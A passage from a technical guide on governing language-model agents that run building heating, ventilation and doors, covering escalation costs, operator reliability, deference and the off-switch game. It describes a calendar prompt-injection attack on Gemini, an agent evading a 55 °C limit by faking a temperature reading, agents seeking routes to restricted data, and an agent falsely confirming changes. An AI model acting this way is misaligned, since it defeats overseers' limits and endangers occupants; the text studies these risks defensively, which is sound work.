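Operators could leave AI control at any time, and ITOps Times also lists continuous monitoring and automatic failover among the eight safety mechanisms.

The local check would catch an instruction corrupted by a fault in the cloud, but not a wrong temperature limit that an engineer had copied into both sets of constraints.

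The energy saving grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*. These figures come from Google, and its data centres have far more sensors and specialist staff than a typical office. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane later tried a related system in two commercial facilities and in 2022 reported savings of about 9% and 13%.

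Most of this design would suit a language model agent, but the confidence estimate is hard to copy. A system that predicts temperatures every five minutes can compare about 8,600 predictions a month with the measured temperatures. An agent that interprets tenants' messages may get only a few dozen clear corrections in that time, and its stated confidence is often too high. Neubauer and colleagues still list control designs with guaranteed response times and verifiable safety as future work for language models in HVAC.

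### A reviewing agent without a veto

Some designs have one language model review another's actions. Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, tested this on simulated wheat over a 241-day season. Each day, one agent chose to irrigate, apply one of three fertilisers or do nothing. A reviewing agent could then approve, increase or decrease the amount, but it couldn't cancel the action or choose a different one. Finally, a deterministic guard checked that the action was valid and within limits.

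In the conditions a conventional learned controller was trained on, the agents grew 69% as much wheat as the controller. With different weather and soil, they grew 6,519 kilograms per hectare and the controller grew 110. In both cases, the agents' use of water and of each fertiliser was less than 28% of the controller's. But Kaushik and colleagues tested one season in each setting and didn't run the system without the reviewer, so it isn't clear how much the reviewer helped.

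The restriction keeps the reviewer from overriding the first agent's choice, and it may prevent an overly cautious reviewer from blocking everything. But a wrong choice is always carried out to some extent unless the guard stops it. If the first agent decides to irrigate a waterlogged field, the reviewer can cut the water from 2 centimetres to 0.5, which is still 50 cubic metres per hectare. In one published example of the system's feedback, a third agent advised the reviewer to reject irrigation while the soil was moist enough, which the reviewer had no power to do.

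A building's reviewer should be able to reject any action, with the equipment's default taking over. Letting a reviewer only reduce an action may be acceptable for fertiliser, where a small dose of the wrong product may do little harm, but it would be dangerous in a building. A reviewer that could only shorten an unlocking command might reduce it from an hour to a minute, which is long enough for an intruder to enter. The reviewer should not be able to increase an action, because that would give a second model a way to cause harm. The deterministic checker is still necessary, since two language models can share the same misunderstanding.

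### Permitted actions that do harm together

A checker that reviews commands one at a time can approve several that are harmful together. Suppose a supply fan delivers 10 cubic metres of air per second to one floor and an exhaust fan removes 9. The surplus of 1 cubic metre per second leaks out and keeps the floor's pressure 5 pascals above the stair's. This pressure difference rises roughly with the square of the surplus. The agent may change either fan's flow by up to 10%.

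| Change | Surplus air (m³/s) | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5 Pa |
| Supply up 10% | 2.0 | 20 Pa |
| Exhaust down 10% | 1.9 | 18 Pa |
| Both | 2.9 | 42 Pa |

The stair door opens towards the stair, so this pressure pushes it open. At 20 pascals the push is about 20 newtons near the handle, so a door closer that pulls with 25 newtons can still shut the door. At 42 pascals the push is about 40 newtons, and the door stays ajar after someone walks through. Until the fire panel stops the fans, the open door can't hold back smoke or stop anyone from entering the floor.

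An engineer who thought of this case could add a rule about the difference between the two airflows. But nobody can write a rule for every combination, because an agent with 500 permitted points has 124,750 pairs of them, before counting groups of three, different values or the order of commands.

Expiry times help because a supply increase the agent commands on Monday will have lapsed before it cuts the exhaust on Thursday. Capping how many commands the agent can have in force at once also reduces the number of possible combinations. The most general protection is to measure the dangerous quantity directly. If a sensor measures the pressure difference across the stair door, the checker can release all the agent's commands when the difference exceeds 22 pascals, whichever combination caused the rise.

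Such limits only work for harm that a sensor can detect. Suppose the agent is allowed to schedule Saturday entry for a tenant, dim the corridor lights to save energy and move the guard's patrol to a busier floor. Each action is sensible on its own, but together they leave an unlocked entrance in a dim corridor with nobody watching it. No sensor detects this combination, but a guard who saw all three changes would probably object.

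## When an agent should ask a person

A guard can object to a bad combination of changes only after seeing it, so someone has to decide when the agent must ask a person. At each step, the agent can carry out its proposed action, take the default action or ask. It should ask when an answer would, on average, prevent more loss than the interruption and delay would cause.

### The cost of each choice

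In the earlier example, the tenant wrote, "Open up the fourth floor on Saturday". Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the tenant wants the doors unlocked, and that this figure is accurate. Unlocking them by mistake leaves the floor open to intruders, at an average cost of $200. If the tenant wants them unlocked and the agent leaves them locked, somebody has to call the guard, which costs $5. Asking the building's operator takes $2 of the operator's time.

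| Choice | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 0.1 × 200 | $20 |
| Leave locked (the default) | 0.9 × 5 | $4.50 |
| Ask an operator who is always right | 2 | $2 |
| Ask an operator who is right 90% of the time | 2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 | $4.45 |

With a perfect operator, asking is clearly best. With an operator who makes one mistake in ten, it beats the default by only five cents. (Conformal prediction, in the earlier example, would have unlocked the doors at 90% without asking, because it ignores what a mistake costs.)

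The operator's reliability also affects when the agent should ask. If the operator is always right, asking is the best choice whenever the agent's confidence is between 40% and 99%. If the operator is right 90% of the time, that range shrinks to between about 90% and 98.6%. The agent should leave the doors locked if its confidence is below the range and unlock them if it is above.

With a range that narrow, a small error in the agent's confidence can lead to the wrong choice. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a weaker model that can hand its task to a stronger one, and finds that the method fails in simulation when the weaker model's confidence is badly calibrated. If the office's agent reports 99.5% when it is right only 90% of the time, it will unlock the doors and lose $20 on average.

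Delay does no harm here if the message arrives on Wednesday. If it arrives when the tenant's staff are already at the door, waiting ten minutes for an answer may cause more trouble than the call to the guard.

### Searching before asking

Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself. For example, the reason somebody lowered the boiler's set point may be in a work order. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody recorded the reason, and that each search finds a recorded reason half the time. The first search then has a 30% chance of succeeding. After three failures, a fourth search has only an 8% chance, because the failures make it less likely that the reason was recorded.

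Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use this calculation in a model of several agents that put questions to the same person. They find that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works. The agent can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer, although the notification will already have interrupted the person.

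The paper also proves that no rule that looks at each agent's task separately can be optimal, because every question delays the others. Its proposed policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, the policy cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so the policy helps with the timing and order of questions but not with operators who give wrong answers. A building with separate agents for heating, doors and lighting could apply the policy by sending all their questions through one queue.

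### How well agents choose their questions

Tests from 2026, none of which took place in a building, suggest that agents often fail to ask when they should and that many of the questions they do ask are unnecessary.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one version the agent should act, and in the other a single change meant that it should refuse or ask. The models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. When the problem appeared only after work had begun, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen it in a tool's output. The agents were no more cautious about actions that changed something than about tasks that only required a report. In 17.8% of the cases where they should have held back, they took no harmful action but didn't explain that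 there was a problem, which in a building could leave a fault unreported all weekend.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed several necessary facts from each task and let the agent ask for them. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91% of the time with complete information and 39% when it had to ask. Its questions covered 61% of the missing facts, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions covered almost as many as Claude's, but only 36% of the questions it asked were about a missing fact. When Claude could read the task but couldn't explore the database, its questions covered just 11% of the missing facts. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss many of the important ones.

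Newer models still ask many unnecessary questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on web tasks, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Only 24% of the 609 questions the models asked concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question didn't recover the performance it lost when users described tasks in their own words. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test on mobile phones, agents often didn't recognise when they needed to ask, although they phrased their questions almost perfectly.

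Telling an agent to be careful doesn't reliably work. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompts about uncertainty can backfire. Training is more promising. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a small model for asking well, which improved both its questions and its success rate.

Contradictory evidence is especially difficult for models. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the models got both versions of such a task right only 28% of the time, their worst result in any category. The healthcare models also handled out-of-date summaries far better than contradictions. The server room with one sensor at 34 °C and another at 22 °C is an example of contradictory evidence. An engineer should therefore have ordinary software compare the two sensors and call a person if they differ by more than, say, 3 °C, whether or not the agent asks.

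For less serious matters, a limit on questions can help. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions. The study counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and another if it was avoidable. Limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced this total by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the total by another 13%.

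Such a limit could apply to comfort questions but shouldn't apply to safety questions, because the lost 6% to 14% could include a critical one. Zhang and colleagues similarly exempted confirmations that the customer-service rules required.

### Whether a person has time to respond

Before harm occurs, a person has to notice the message, understand it, decide what to do and do it, and then the equipment has to respond. In the earlier server-room example, all of this has to happen in the 2.6 minutes that the room takes to warm from 22 °C to 35 °C. A guard might need longer than that just to reach the room. The agent should still call someone, but the room needs automatic protection.

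Slower hazards can mislead in the opposite direction, because the last useful moment to call may come long before anything looks dangerous. Suppose the office boiler's burner fails at 6 p.m. on a Friday, when it is −5 °C outside and 21 °C in the rooms. With the 20-hour time constant used earlier, the rooms reach 5 °C at about 1 p.m. on Saturday, and pipes near the outside walls may then be close to freezing. If a technician needs four hours to arrive and five to repair the burner, somebody has to call by 4 a.m.

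At 4 a.m. the rooms are still at about 11 °C, so a low-temperature alarm set at 8 °C would not sound until about 8 a.m., nearly four hours too late. The engineer should therefore choose the alarm temperature by working out how early someone must be called to prevent the harm. The agent can do better by reporting the burner failure at 6 p.m., when a call won't wake anyone.

### How much credit an operator gets

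Engineers who follow IEC 61511 can count a person's response to an alarm as protection, but they usually give it little credit. They don't have to follow the full standard to claim that the response reduces a risk by up to a factor of ten, according to *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2003), an Indian edition of the standard's guidance. To claim a larger reduction, they have to design the sensor, the alarm display, the human response and the equipment the operator uses as one system that meets the standard. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* gives the same limit under a newer edition.

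The factor of ten matches the typical failure rate that HSE gives for operators, which is one in ten demands. The rate is one in 100 at best. However, *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* describes some practitioners who give no credit and others who claim more than a factor of ten.

The credit depends on several conditions, which come from the IEC guidance and from *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*:

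- The alarm is clear, and the correct response is in writing.
- The operator has training in that response and enough time to complete it.
- The alarm has its own sensor, separate from the safety system and from any control loop that could cause the hazard.
- The person who responds didn't cause the problem.
- Evidence, such as a timed drill, shows that the operator can respond in time.

In the earlier boiler calculation, a limit switch and a relief valve kept accidents to one in 10,000 years. An operator who stopped nine out of ten overheats would reduce this to one in 100,000 years, provided a separate sensor raised the alarm directly. If the operator learned about the overheat only from the agent that caused it, an engineer should not count the operator as a safeguard, because the alarm wouldn't be independent of the agent.

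### How many alarms one person can handle

Operators respond less reliably when they get too many alarms. Engineers commonly use three documents to manage the load: ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation; IEC 62682, its international counterpart; and *Alarm Systems* (Publication 191), from EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users. The current edition of *Alarm Systems* is the fourth, published in 2024.

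Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared EEMUA's recommendations with averages from industry.

| | Alarms per day | Peak in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA's recommendation | 144 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 180 |
| Power | 2,000 | 350 |
| Other | 900 | 180 |

The averages are old, but the consequences of such peaks are well known. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* cites the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or about one every 2.4 seconds.

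IChemE, the British institution for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands (2018), in *How Much Risk Can Safety Alarms Reduce?*, connect alarm rates and time in flood with how much risk reduction can be credited to an operator. Fewer than six alarms an hour, with less than 1% of the time in flood, suggests an unstressed operator. It may be right to give no credit if there are more than 12 alarms an hour, if more than 5% of the time is in flood, or if nobody measures the alarm load.

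There isn't one agreed limit. An example table from Emerson, a maker of control systems, sets a target of fewer than 12 alarms an hour and calls for action only above 18. The lower figure of six an hour suits the office better because its facilities manager has other work to do.

The agent's questions count towards the limit of six alarms an hour. If it asks one question a day about each of the office's 40 rooms, the manager gets five an hour over an eight-hour day, which allows only one other alarm an hour. A power cut could trigger 40 messages at once. The agent should combine those into one message, but safety alarms should still go directly to the operator in case the agent's summary leaves one out.

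False alarms also do harm because, according to Fialkowski and colleagues, operators lose confidence and their response falls towards zero as the share of false alarms rises towards 50%. This is expert judgement, and they give no measurements. It is still a good reason to have the agent log comfort problems that need no action, without interrupting anyone.

### When approval becomes a habit

People can also answer promptly without thinking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used an AI programming agent. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

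An operator like this can look reliable. Suppose the operator in the first example approves 97% of the correct actions but catches only 13.6% of the wrong ones. The operator is still right 89% of the time, but asking now costs about $19.40 on average, almost as much as unlocking the doors without asking. Owners who measure only how often operators are right would miss this, so they should also test operators with a few deliberately wrong proposals that the software can't carry out.

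In the same experiment, an automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approvals with the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little at stake. An operator who knows a building might do much better, but that would need to be tested.

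Asking fewer, larger questions may help. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of those users probably just prefer a different plan, but an operator is more likely to spot a problem in one plan for the weekend than in 30 separate requests to change a damper.

People who rely on the agent can also become less able to take over from it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. In the office, the manager could practise running the boiler without the agent a few times a year.

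### What the message should contain

A good escalation message covers what the agent knows, what it doesn't know, what it proposes, when it needs an answer and what will happen without one. For the cold sixth floor, it could be:

> At 8:10 the sixth floor was at 18.4 °C (target 21 °C). Its heating valve is fully open, but the boiler water is only 48 °C. Somebody lowered the boiler's set point from 65 °C to 50 °C last week, and the work orders contain no reason for the change. Should I raise the set point to 60 °C until 6 p.m. or leave it at 50 °C? If I don't have an answer by 8:45, I will leave it at 50 °C and call the duty engineer.

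The time of the reading helps the manager notice stale data. Saying that the reason is missing gives the manager a chance to remember it or object. Choosing between two temperatures takes slightly more thought than pressing a button marked "approve", which may reduce careless approvals, although no building study has tested this.

The message also meets Zhang and colleagues' readability criteria. It is short, avoids jargon, makes clear what the agent needs and why, contains only one request, and names a concrete action. The agent can link to a long diagnosis instead of including it. For an urgent hazard, the action and the deadline should come first.

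### When nobody answers

The agent should never treat silence as approval. If harm could develop while the agent waits, it should take the default action before it sends the question. An engineer can also decide in advance that the agent will take a protective step if it gets no reply, as in the earlier case where it starts the fire alarm if the guard doesn't answer.

If each contact has a 70% chance of answering within ten minutes, calling two raises the chance of an answer to 91%, as long as they miss calls for unrelated reasons. If a phone fault or a staff party makes both unreachable 5% of the time, the chance drops to about 86%. The second contact should therefore be someone in a different place whom the agent can reach by a different route, such as a staffed monitoring station.

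When there is plenty of time, the agent can call one person and then the other. When there isn't, it should call both at once and require one of them to accept the task, because otherwise each may assume the other is dealing with it. The person who accepts may still not act, so the deadline should keep running until a sensor shows that the problem is under control. Ordinary software should run the timer for this deadline, in case the agent crashes after sending the message.

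Interrupting someone costs more at night, when nobody is on duty. If waking the manager costs $50, the agent should leave the fourth floor locked and ask about Saturday in the morning, because that default costs only $4.50. But if nobody has answered about the burner failure by the end of the evening, the agent should keep calling through the night, because no default setting can repair a burner and burst pipes could cost thousands of dollars.

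A person who has just woken up may misunderstand the message, so the office should allow more time for a response at night and expect more mistakes. Where nobody can respond overnight, the engineer should limit the agent during those hours to changes that the ordinary controls can reverse by themselves.

A late answer may also be out of date. By the time the manager approves 60 °C boiler water at noon, the sun may already have warmed the sixth floor to 21 °C. Each approval should therefore expire at the deadline in the message. After that, the agent has to read the temperatures again and, if the floor is still cold, ask a new question.

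## Whose instructions an agent should follow

An answer from a person helps only if the agent acts on it and the person had the authority to give it. Deference means accepting a person's or a safety system's decision over the agent's own judgement. Escalation is the earlier step of handing a decision to somebody else. An agent can escalate without deferring, for example if it asks the manager about the boiler, is told to leave it at 50 °C and raises the water to 60 °C anyway. It can also defer without escalating, as when a guard presses a stop button and the agent stops.

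### An order of authority

The office's agent may get conflicting instructions from several people and systems on the same morning. The table lists a proposed order of authority, starting with the highest.

| Source | Reason for its place |
|---|---|
| Certified safety systems | They have their own sensors, and no message can talk them out of acting |
| Emergency services on site | They can see the hazard and have the training to deal with it |
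| Duty operator | The operator knows today's conditions, which a written policy may not cover |
| Owner's policy | It takes account of everyone in the building |
| Occupants | They know whether they are cold, but each speaks for one person or company |
| Text found in documents | It has no authority, because anyone could have written it |

This order follows the way buildings already divide responsibility. None of the agent trials described earlier tested it.

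Firefighters' commands rarely conflict with the safety systems, because firefighters give them through certified switches. The operator's authority is limited to the job the owner defines. An operator can run the heating on a Sunday against the energy policy, but can't add a friend to the door access list. Documents are still useful as evidence. If a work order calls for 50 °C boiler water until a leaking joint is repaired, the agent should ask the operator about the joint before changing anything.

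An agent has to judge an instruction's authority by how it arrives, not by the name attached to it, so an email signed by the fire chief carries only the authority of an email. BACnet's priority levels can enforce part of the order of authority once commands reach the equipment, but they can't help the agent decide which email to believe.

### The off-switch game

Putting people above the agent may seem to waste what the agent knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed why an agent built to serve a person can still do better by letting that person decide. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The robot doesn't know U, which is negative if the action does harm. It has three choices:

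- It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational person who knows U allows the action if U is positive and otherwise presses the off switch, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

The expression max(U, 0) means the larger of U and 0, so its average can't be less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore at least as good as the better of the other two choices. If the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm, waiting is strictly better.

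In the office, the agent plans to raise the boiler water to 60 °C. Suppose there is an 80% chance that this brings $100 of benefit and a 20% chance that it causes $300 of damage, because somebody lowered the set point to protect a leaking joint. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $300 = $20 on average. An operator who knows about the joint would stop the change only if it were harmful, so waiting for the operator's decision is worth 0.8 × $100 = $80 on average.

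The extra $60 comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about U. An agent certain of U would gain nothing by waiting, and it would do better by disabling the switch if it expected the operator to make even occasional mistakes.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the operator makes the right decision with probability p, whether the change is harmful or not. Waiting is worth 80p − 60(1 − p) dollars, which is more than the $20 from acting at once if p is above 57%. If the operator is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth $66. But if the agent is 99% sure that the change is harmless, acting at once is worth $96, and waiting is better only if the operator is right more than 97% of the time.

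Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's errors. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

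The building's agent should not decide which operators are too unreliable to obey, because agents are often overconfident. If the agent is 99% sure that an action is good when the true probability is 80%, it will overrule the operator who is right 90% of the time, and earn $20 on average instead of $66. An engineer should decide in advance who can stop the agent, and the stop should work without the agent's cooperation. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, for example, used an access token that could be revoked.

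An agent can also misunderstand what people want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from the orders. The second robot does better if the person sometimes errs and the robot's model of them is accurate. But if its model leaves out something the person cares about, it disobeys too often and can do worse than the robot that follows every order.

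An operator might tell the agent to run the fans at full speed overnight to dry a flooded carpet. If the agent's model of the operator includes only comfort and energy use, the order looks like a mistake because it wastes energy and makes nobody more comfortable. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should tend to obey while such models remain unreliable.

### An order to turn off the ventilation

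A duty operator smells gas near the boiler room and orders the agent to turn off the room's ventilation. The operator may be thinking of a fire, when ordinary fans should stop. But if gas is leaking inside the room, the fan is diluting it. In a 60-cubic-metre room with a leak of 2 cubic metres an hour and a fan supplying 300 cubic metres of fresh air an hour, gas makes up about 0.7% of the air. If the agent turns the fan off, the gas reaches 5%, roughly the level at which natural gas can explode, in about 80 minutes, and sooner near the ceiling, where it collects.

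The operator may also be right. If the gas is coming from a broken main in the street, the fan is drawing it into the building. The agent has the detector reading, but the operator may have heard about the broken main.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied situations in which a person and an AI each know something the other doesn't. In one example, the person wants to delete files and the AI has a program that might do it. Only the person knows whether the computer is old or new, and only the AI knows which kind of computer the program was made for. A program for new computers crashes an old one, while a program for old computers does little harm on a new one. If the AI always waits for approval, the average payoff is 1. If it runs a program for old computers without asking and asks only before running one for new computers, the average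 is 1.75. So waiting can be worse than acting even when the person is perfectly rational.

They also prove that if one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make the decision alone. (The theory assumes that asking has no downside and there is only one decision.) The agent should therefore reply to the operator with the gas reading, explain that stopping the fan could let gas build up, and ask whether the gas is coming from outside. Meanwhile, it should leave the fan as it is, since switching electrical equipment can make a spark. It should also tell people to leave and call the gas emergency service.

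If the operator repeats the order without explaining it, the agent faces a harder choice. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) that a user should be able to override a machine's refusal if only the user is in danger, but not if the order endangers other people, who haven't accepted the risk. Users who override a refusal would also have to prove their authority and accept liability. Almost every order in a building affects other people, so under this rule one faulty detector could leave an operator unable to override a language model's refusal.

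A reasonable compromise is for the agent to decline to send the command but never to prevent the operator from turning the fan off by hand. The operator can use a switch outside the boiler room, and the agent must not turn the fan back on. If walking to the switch takes two minutes, the fan brings in another 10 cubic metres of air. Even if 1% of that air were gas, the concentration in the room would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. The delay therefore adds little danger if the operator is right and gives them time to reconsider if they are wrong.

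### Authority to stop and authority to weaken protection

Suppose a tenant reports a burning smell from a fan. Stopping a working fan costs $20 in lost comfort, while leaving a burning one on costs $5,000. The agent should stop the fan if there is more than a 0.4% chance that the report is right, so it should act on such a report from almost anyone.

Suppose the tenant instead asks the agent to bypass the fan's overheating cut-out, which keeps tripping for no apparent reason. If the cut-out is faulty, the bypass saves $20, but if the fan really is overheating, the bypass costs $5,000. The agent would have to be more than 99.6% sure that the cut-out was faulty for the bypass to be worthwhile. An agent should therefore accept an instruction to stop even from someone with little authority, but require much more authority before it weakens a protection.

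Somebody could abuse this rule by sending stop messages all weekend until the building freezes. An unconfirmed stop should therefore expire after perhaps 15 minutes unless the operator extends it, and the same person shouldn't be able to repeat it immediately. When it is −5 °C outside, stopping the heating for 15 minutes cools the office by only about 0.3 °C.

A case is harder when someone emails the agent to report a fire on the fourth floor and ask it to unlock the doors. Unlocked doors are a safe state in a fire, so an agent that accepted every move to a safe state would obey, and an intruder who had forged the email could walk in. Weak authority is therefore enough only when the action doesn't weaken protection against any hazard, including intrusion.

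Refusing to unlock the doors does very little harm, because the fire panel releases the exits without the agent's help. Suppose half of these emails are genuine and the panel fails to release the doors in one fire out of 1,000. Then, out of 2,000 emails, unlocking the doors would help once and let an intruder in up to 1,000 times. The agent should still call the guard and the fire service, since a real fire may have started out of reach of any detector.

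| Request | Hazard it could make worse | Who can authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop raising the boiler temperature | None, if the stop is brief | Anyone in the building |
| Stop the server room's cooling | Overheating | Duty operator, after confirmation |
| Unlock the doors because of a fire | Intrusion | Fire panel or emergency services on site |
| Turn off ventilation in a suspected gas leak | Explosion | Emergency services, or the operator at the fan's switch |

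### Instructions hidden in a calendar

The forged email would have to convince the agent that there was a fire. Prompt injection is more direct. An attacker places text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats the text as an instruction.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this with Google's Gemini assistants, using only their own accounts. They planted text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user later asked an ordinary question, such as one about upcoming events, the assistant read the planted text and followed it. In an apartment, it opened the windows and switched on the boiler. The calendar had no control over the windows or boiler, but the assistant could use its home-control tools after reading the calendar.

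The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. Their scale, which they adapted from a car cybersecurity standard, combines the severity of the harm with how practical the attack is. The ratings are their own judgement and apply to homes. They counted switching on a boiler as a moderate harm and opening a window as a severe one, because a burglar could climb in. Locking people in an office stairwell during a fire would belong in the top category, which covers threats to life.

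Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google in February 2025. In a statement on the researchers' website, Google called the scenarios theoretical, but it had put several teams to work on them. It began requiring users to explicitly approve risky operations, including device control, and improved its detection of planted instructions and suspicious links. Google then reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences worked. The researchers estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. But Google ran these tests itself, and future attackers may try something the variations didn't cover.

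An office that heats its meeting rooms according to calendar bookings has a similar weakness. Attackers could also plant text in work orders, equipment manuals or the descriptions of devices on the network.

One defence is to separate data from instructions. A model with no write access could read incoming messages and fill in a form with the floor, the type of request and the time. Ordinary software would reject any value that wasn't on a fixed list, and only the completed form would reach the agent that sends commands. A form for heating requests would have no field for a planted sentence about opening windows.

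A forged request to open the fourth floor on Saturday would still pass, because it fits the form. The office should therefore confirm door requests through another channel, such as a call to the tenant's number on file. An attacker would then have to control both the tenant's email and phone.

Ordinary software should write the confirmation from the actual command, for example "Unlock the fourth-floor doors from 9:00 to 17:00 on Saturday". If the agent wrote it, planted text could make the agent describe the command as harmless. People tend to approve frequent requests out of habit, so the office should reserve these confirmations for doors and other high-risk equipment.

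### When occupants disagree

Genuine requests can also conflict. Montet, Löwenmark and colleagues tested an early case in *Integration of Large Language Models into Control Systems for Shared Appliances* (2024), where GPT-4 controlled a simulated boiler for three invented people who preferred 20 °C, 21 °C and 22 °C.

The agent always followed the latest request unless it was completely inappropriate, such as one for 42 °C. When one user insisted, the agent ignored the other users and set temperatures much too cold for a building. It also sometimes confirmed changes that it hadn't made.

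The agent could see only the last two messages, so it had little chance to weigh earlier requests. Montet and colleagues expected newer software to do much better. But a more capable agent still needs a rule for deciding whose comfort counts, and following the latest request favors whoever asks most often.

The owner could instead have the agent use the median preference, which is 21 °C in this case. If the person who prefers 22 °C claims to want 30 °C, the average rises from 21 °C to 23.7 °C, but the median doesn't change, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating.

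A median also ignores how much each person suffers. Montet and colleagues ask whether it is worse to freeze or to sweat, and whether it is easier to put on a jacket than to dress for the heat. Someone ill may need at least 22 °C whatever the others prefer. The owner's policy should therefore set limits that protect health, and the agent can apply the median within them. The agent should also ask people who rarely complain, since some such people may have gone without heat in the Yokohama trial.

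### When the agent meets a restriction

An agent should also defer to limits that somebody set in advance. Suppose the agent tries to set the boiler water to 60 °C and the checking program rejects the command because the limit is 55 °C. The boiler sets its water temperature partly from the outdoor temperature reading, and the agent discovers that it can overwrite that reading. If it enters −15 °C, the boiler will heat the water to 60 °C without a command.

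Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, an agent should therefore stop if it can't complete a task within the rules. Microsoft intends the code to guide its models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, so the draft isn't evidence of how current models behave.

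OpenAI relies more on judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which it published in October 2026, says that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. In the boiler example this leads to the same result, because whoever set the limit at 55 °C clearly didn't want water at 60 °C.

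The two approaches could differ if the limit looked like a typing error, such as 5 °C instead of 55 °C. An agent using its judgement might decide that the owner wanted a warm floor and find another way to heat it, while an agent that failed the task would leave the floor cold until somebody corrected the limit. Failing the task is the better rule for a building because it usually causes an hour or two of discomfort, and an engineer can test whether the agent follows the rule without knowing how the model reasons.

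According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In an office building, the contractor who sets up the agent is the developer, and the duty operator and the tenants are all users. OpenAI's chain of command doesn't rank these users against each other, so the contractor has to give the operator more authority than the tenants.

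Written rules don't guarantee that an agent will stop. The smart-home agent that Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested looked for another way to get restricted information, but its limited set of tools held it back. Engineers therefore shouldn't rely on an agent to restrain itself.

In the office, the checking program could treat some rejections as the end of the task. After rejecting the 60 °C command, it would block the agent from changing anything that affects the boiler water, including the outdoor temperature reading, until the operator responds. An engineer would have to list everything that affects the water in advance and would probably miss something, so the program should also show the operator the rejected command and whatever the agent tries next.

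## Testing agents in simulation and digital twins

An engineer who lists everything that affects the boiler water will probably miss something. It is much safer to find the omission in a simulated building, where the agent can overheat the boiler repeatedly without hurting anyone. But no single program simulates heat, smoke, people and locks equally well, so the engineer has to know what each program leaves out before trusting a good result.

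### What the tools can and cannot simulate

EnergyPlus, a free program that the US Department of Energy supports, calculates how heat moves through a building over hours, days and seasons. It can estimate how fast the office cools after the boiler fails, but it is less suitable for testing commands to equipment. *Building optimization testing framework (BOPTEST) for simulation-based benchmarking of control strategies* (Blum, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) explains that EnergyPlus's control inputs differ from those in real buildings, that it can't take steps shorter than a minute, and that it doesn't model how pressure drives flow through pipes and ducts. A damper command that would damage a real duct could therefore look harmless in EnergyPlus.

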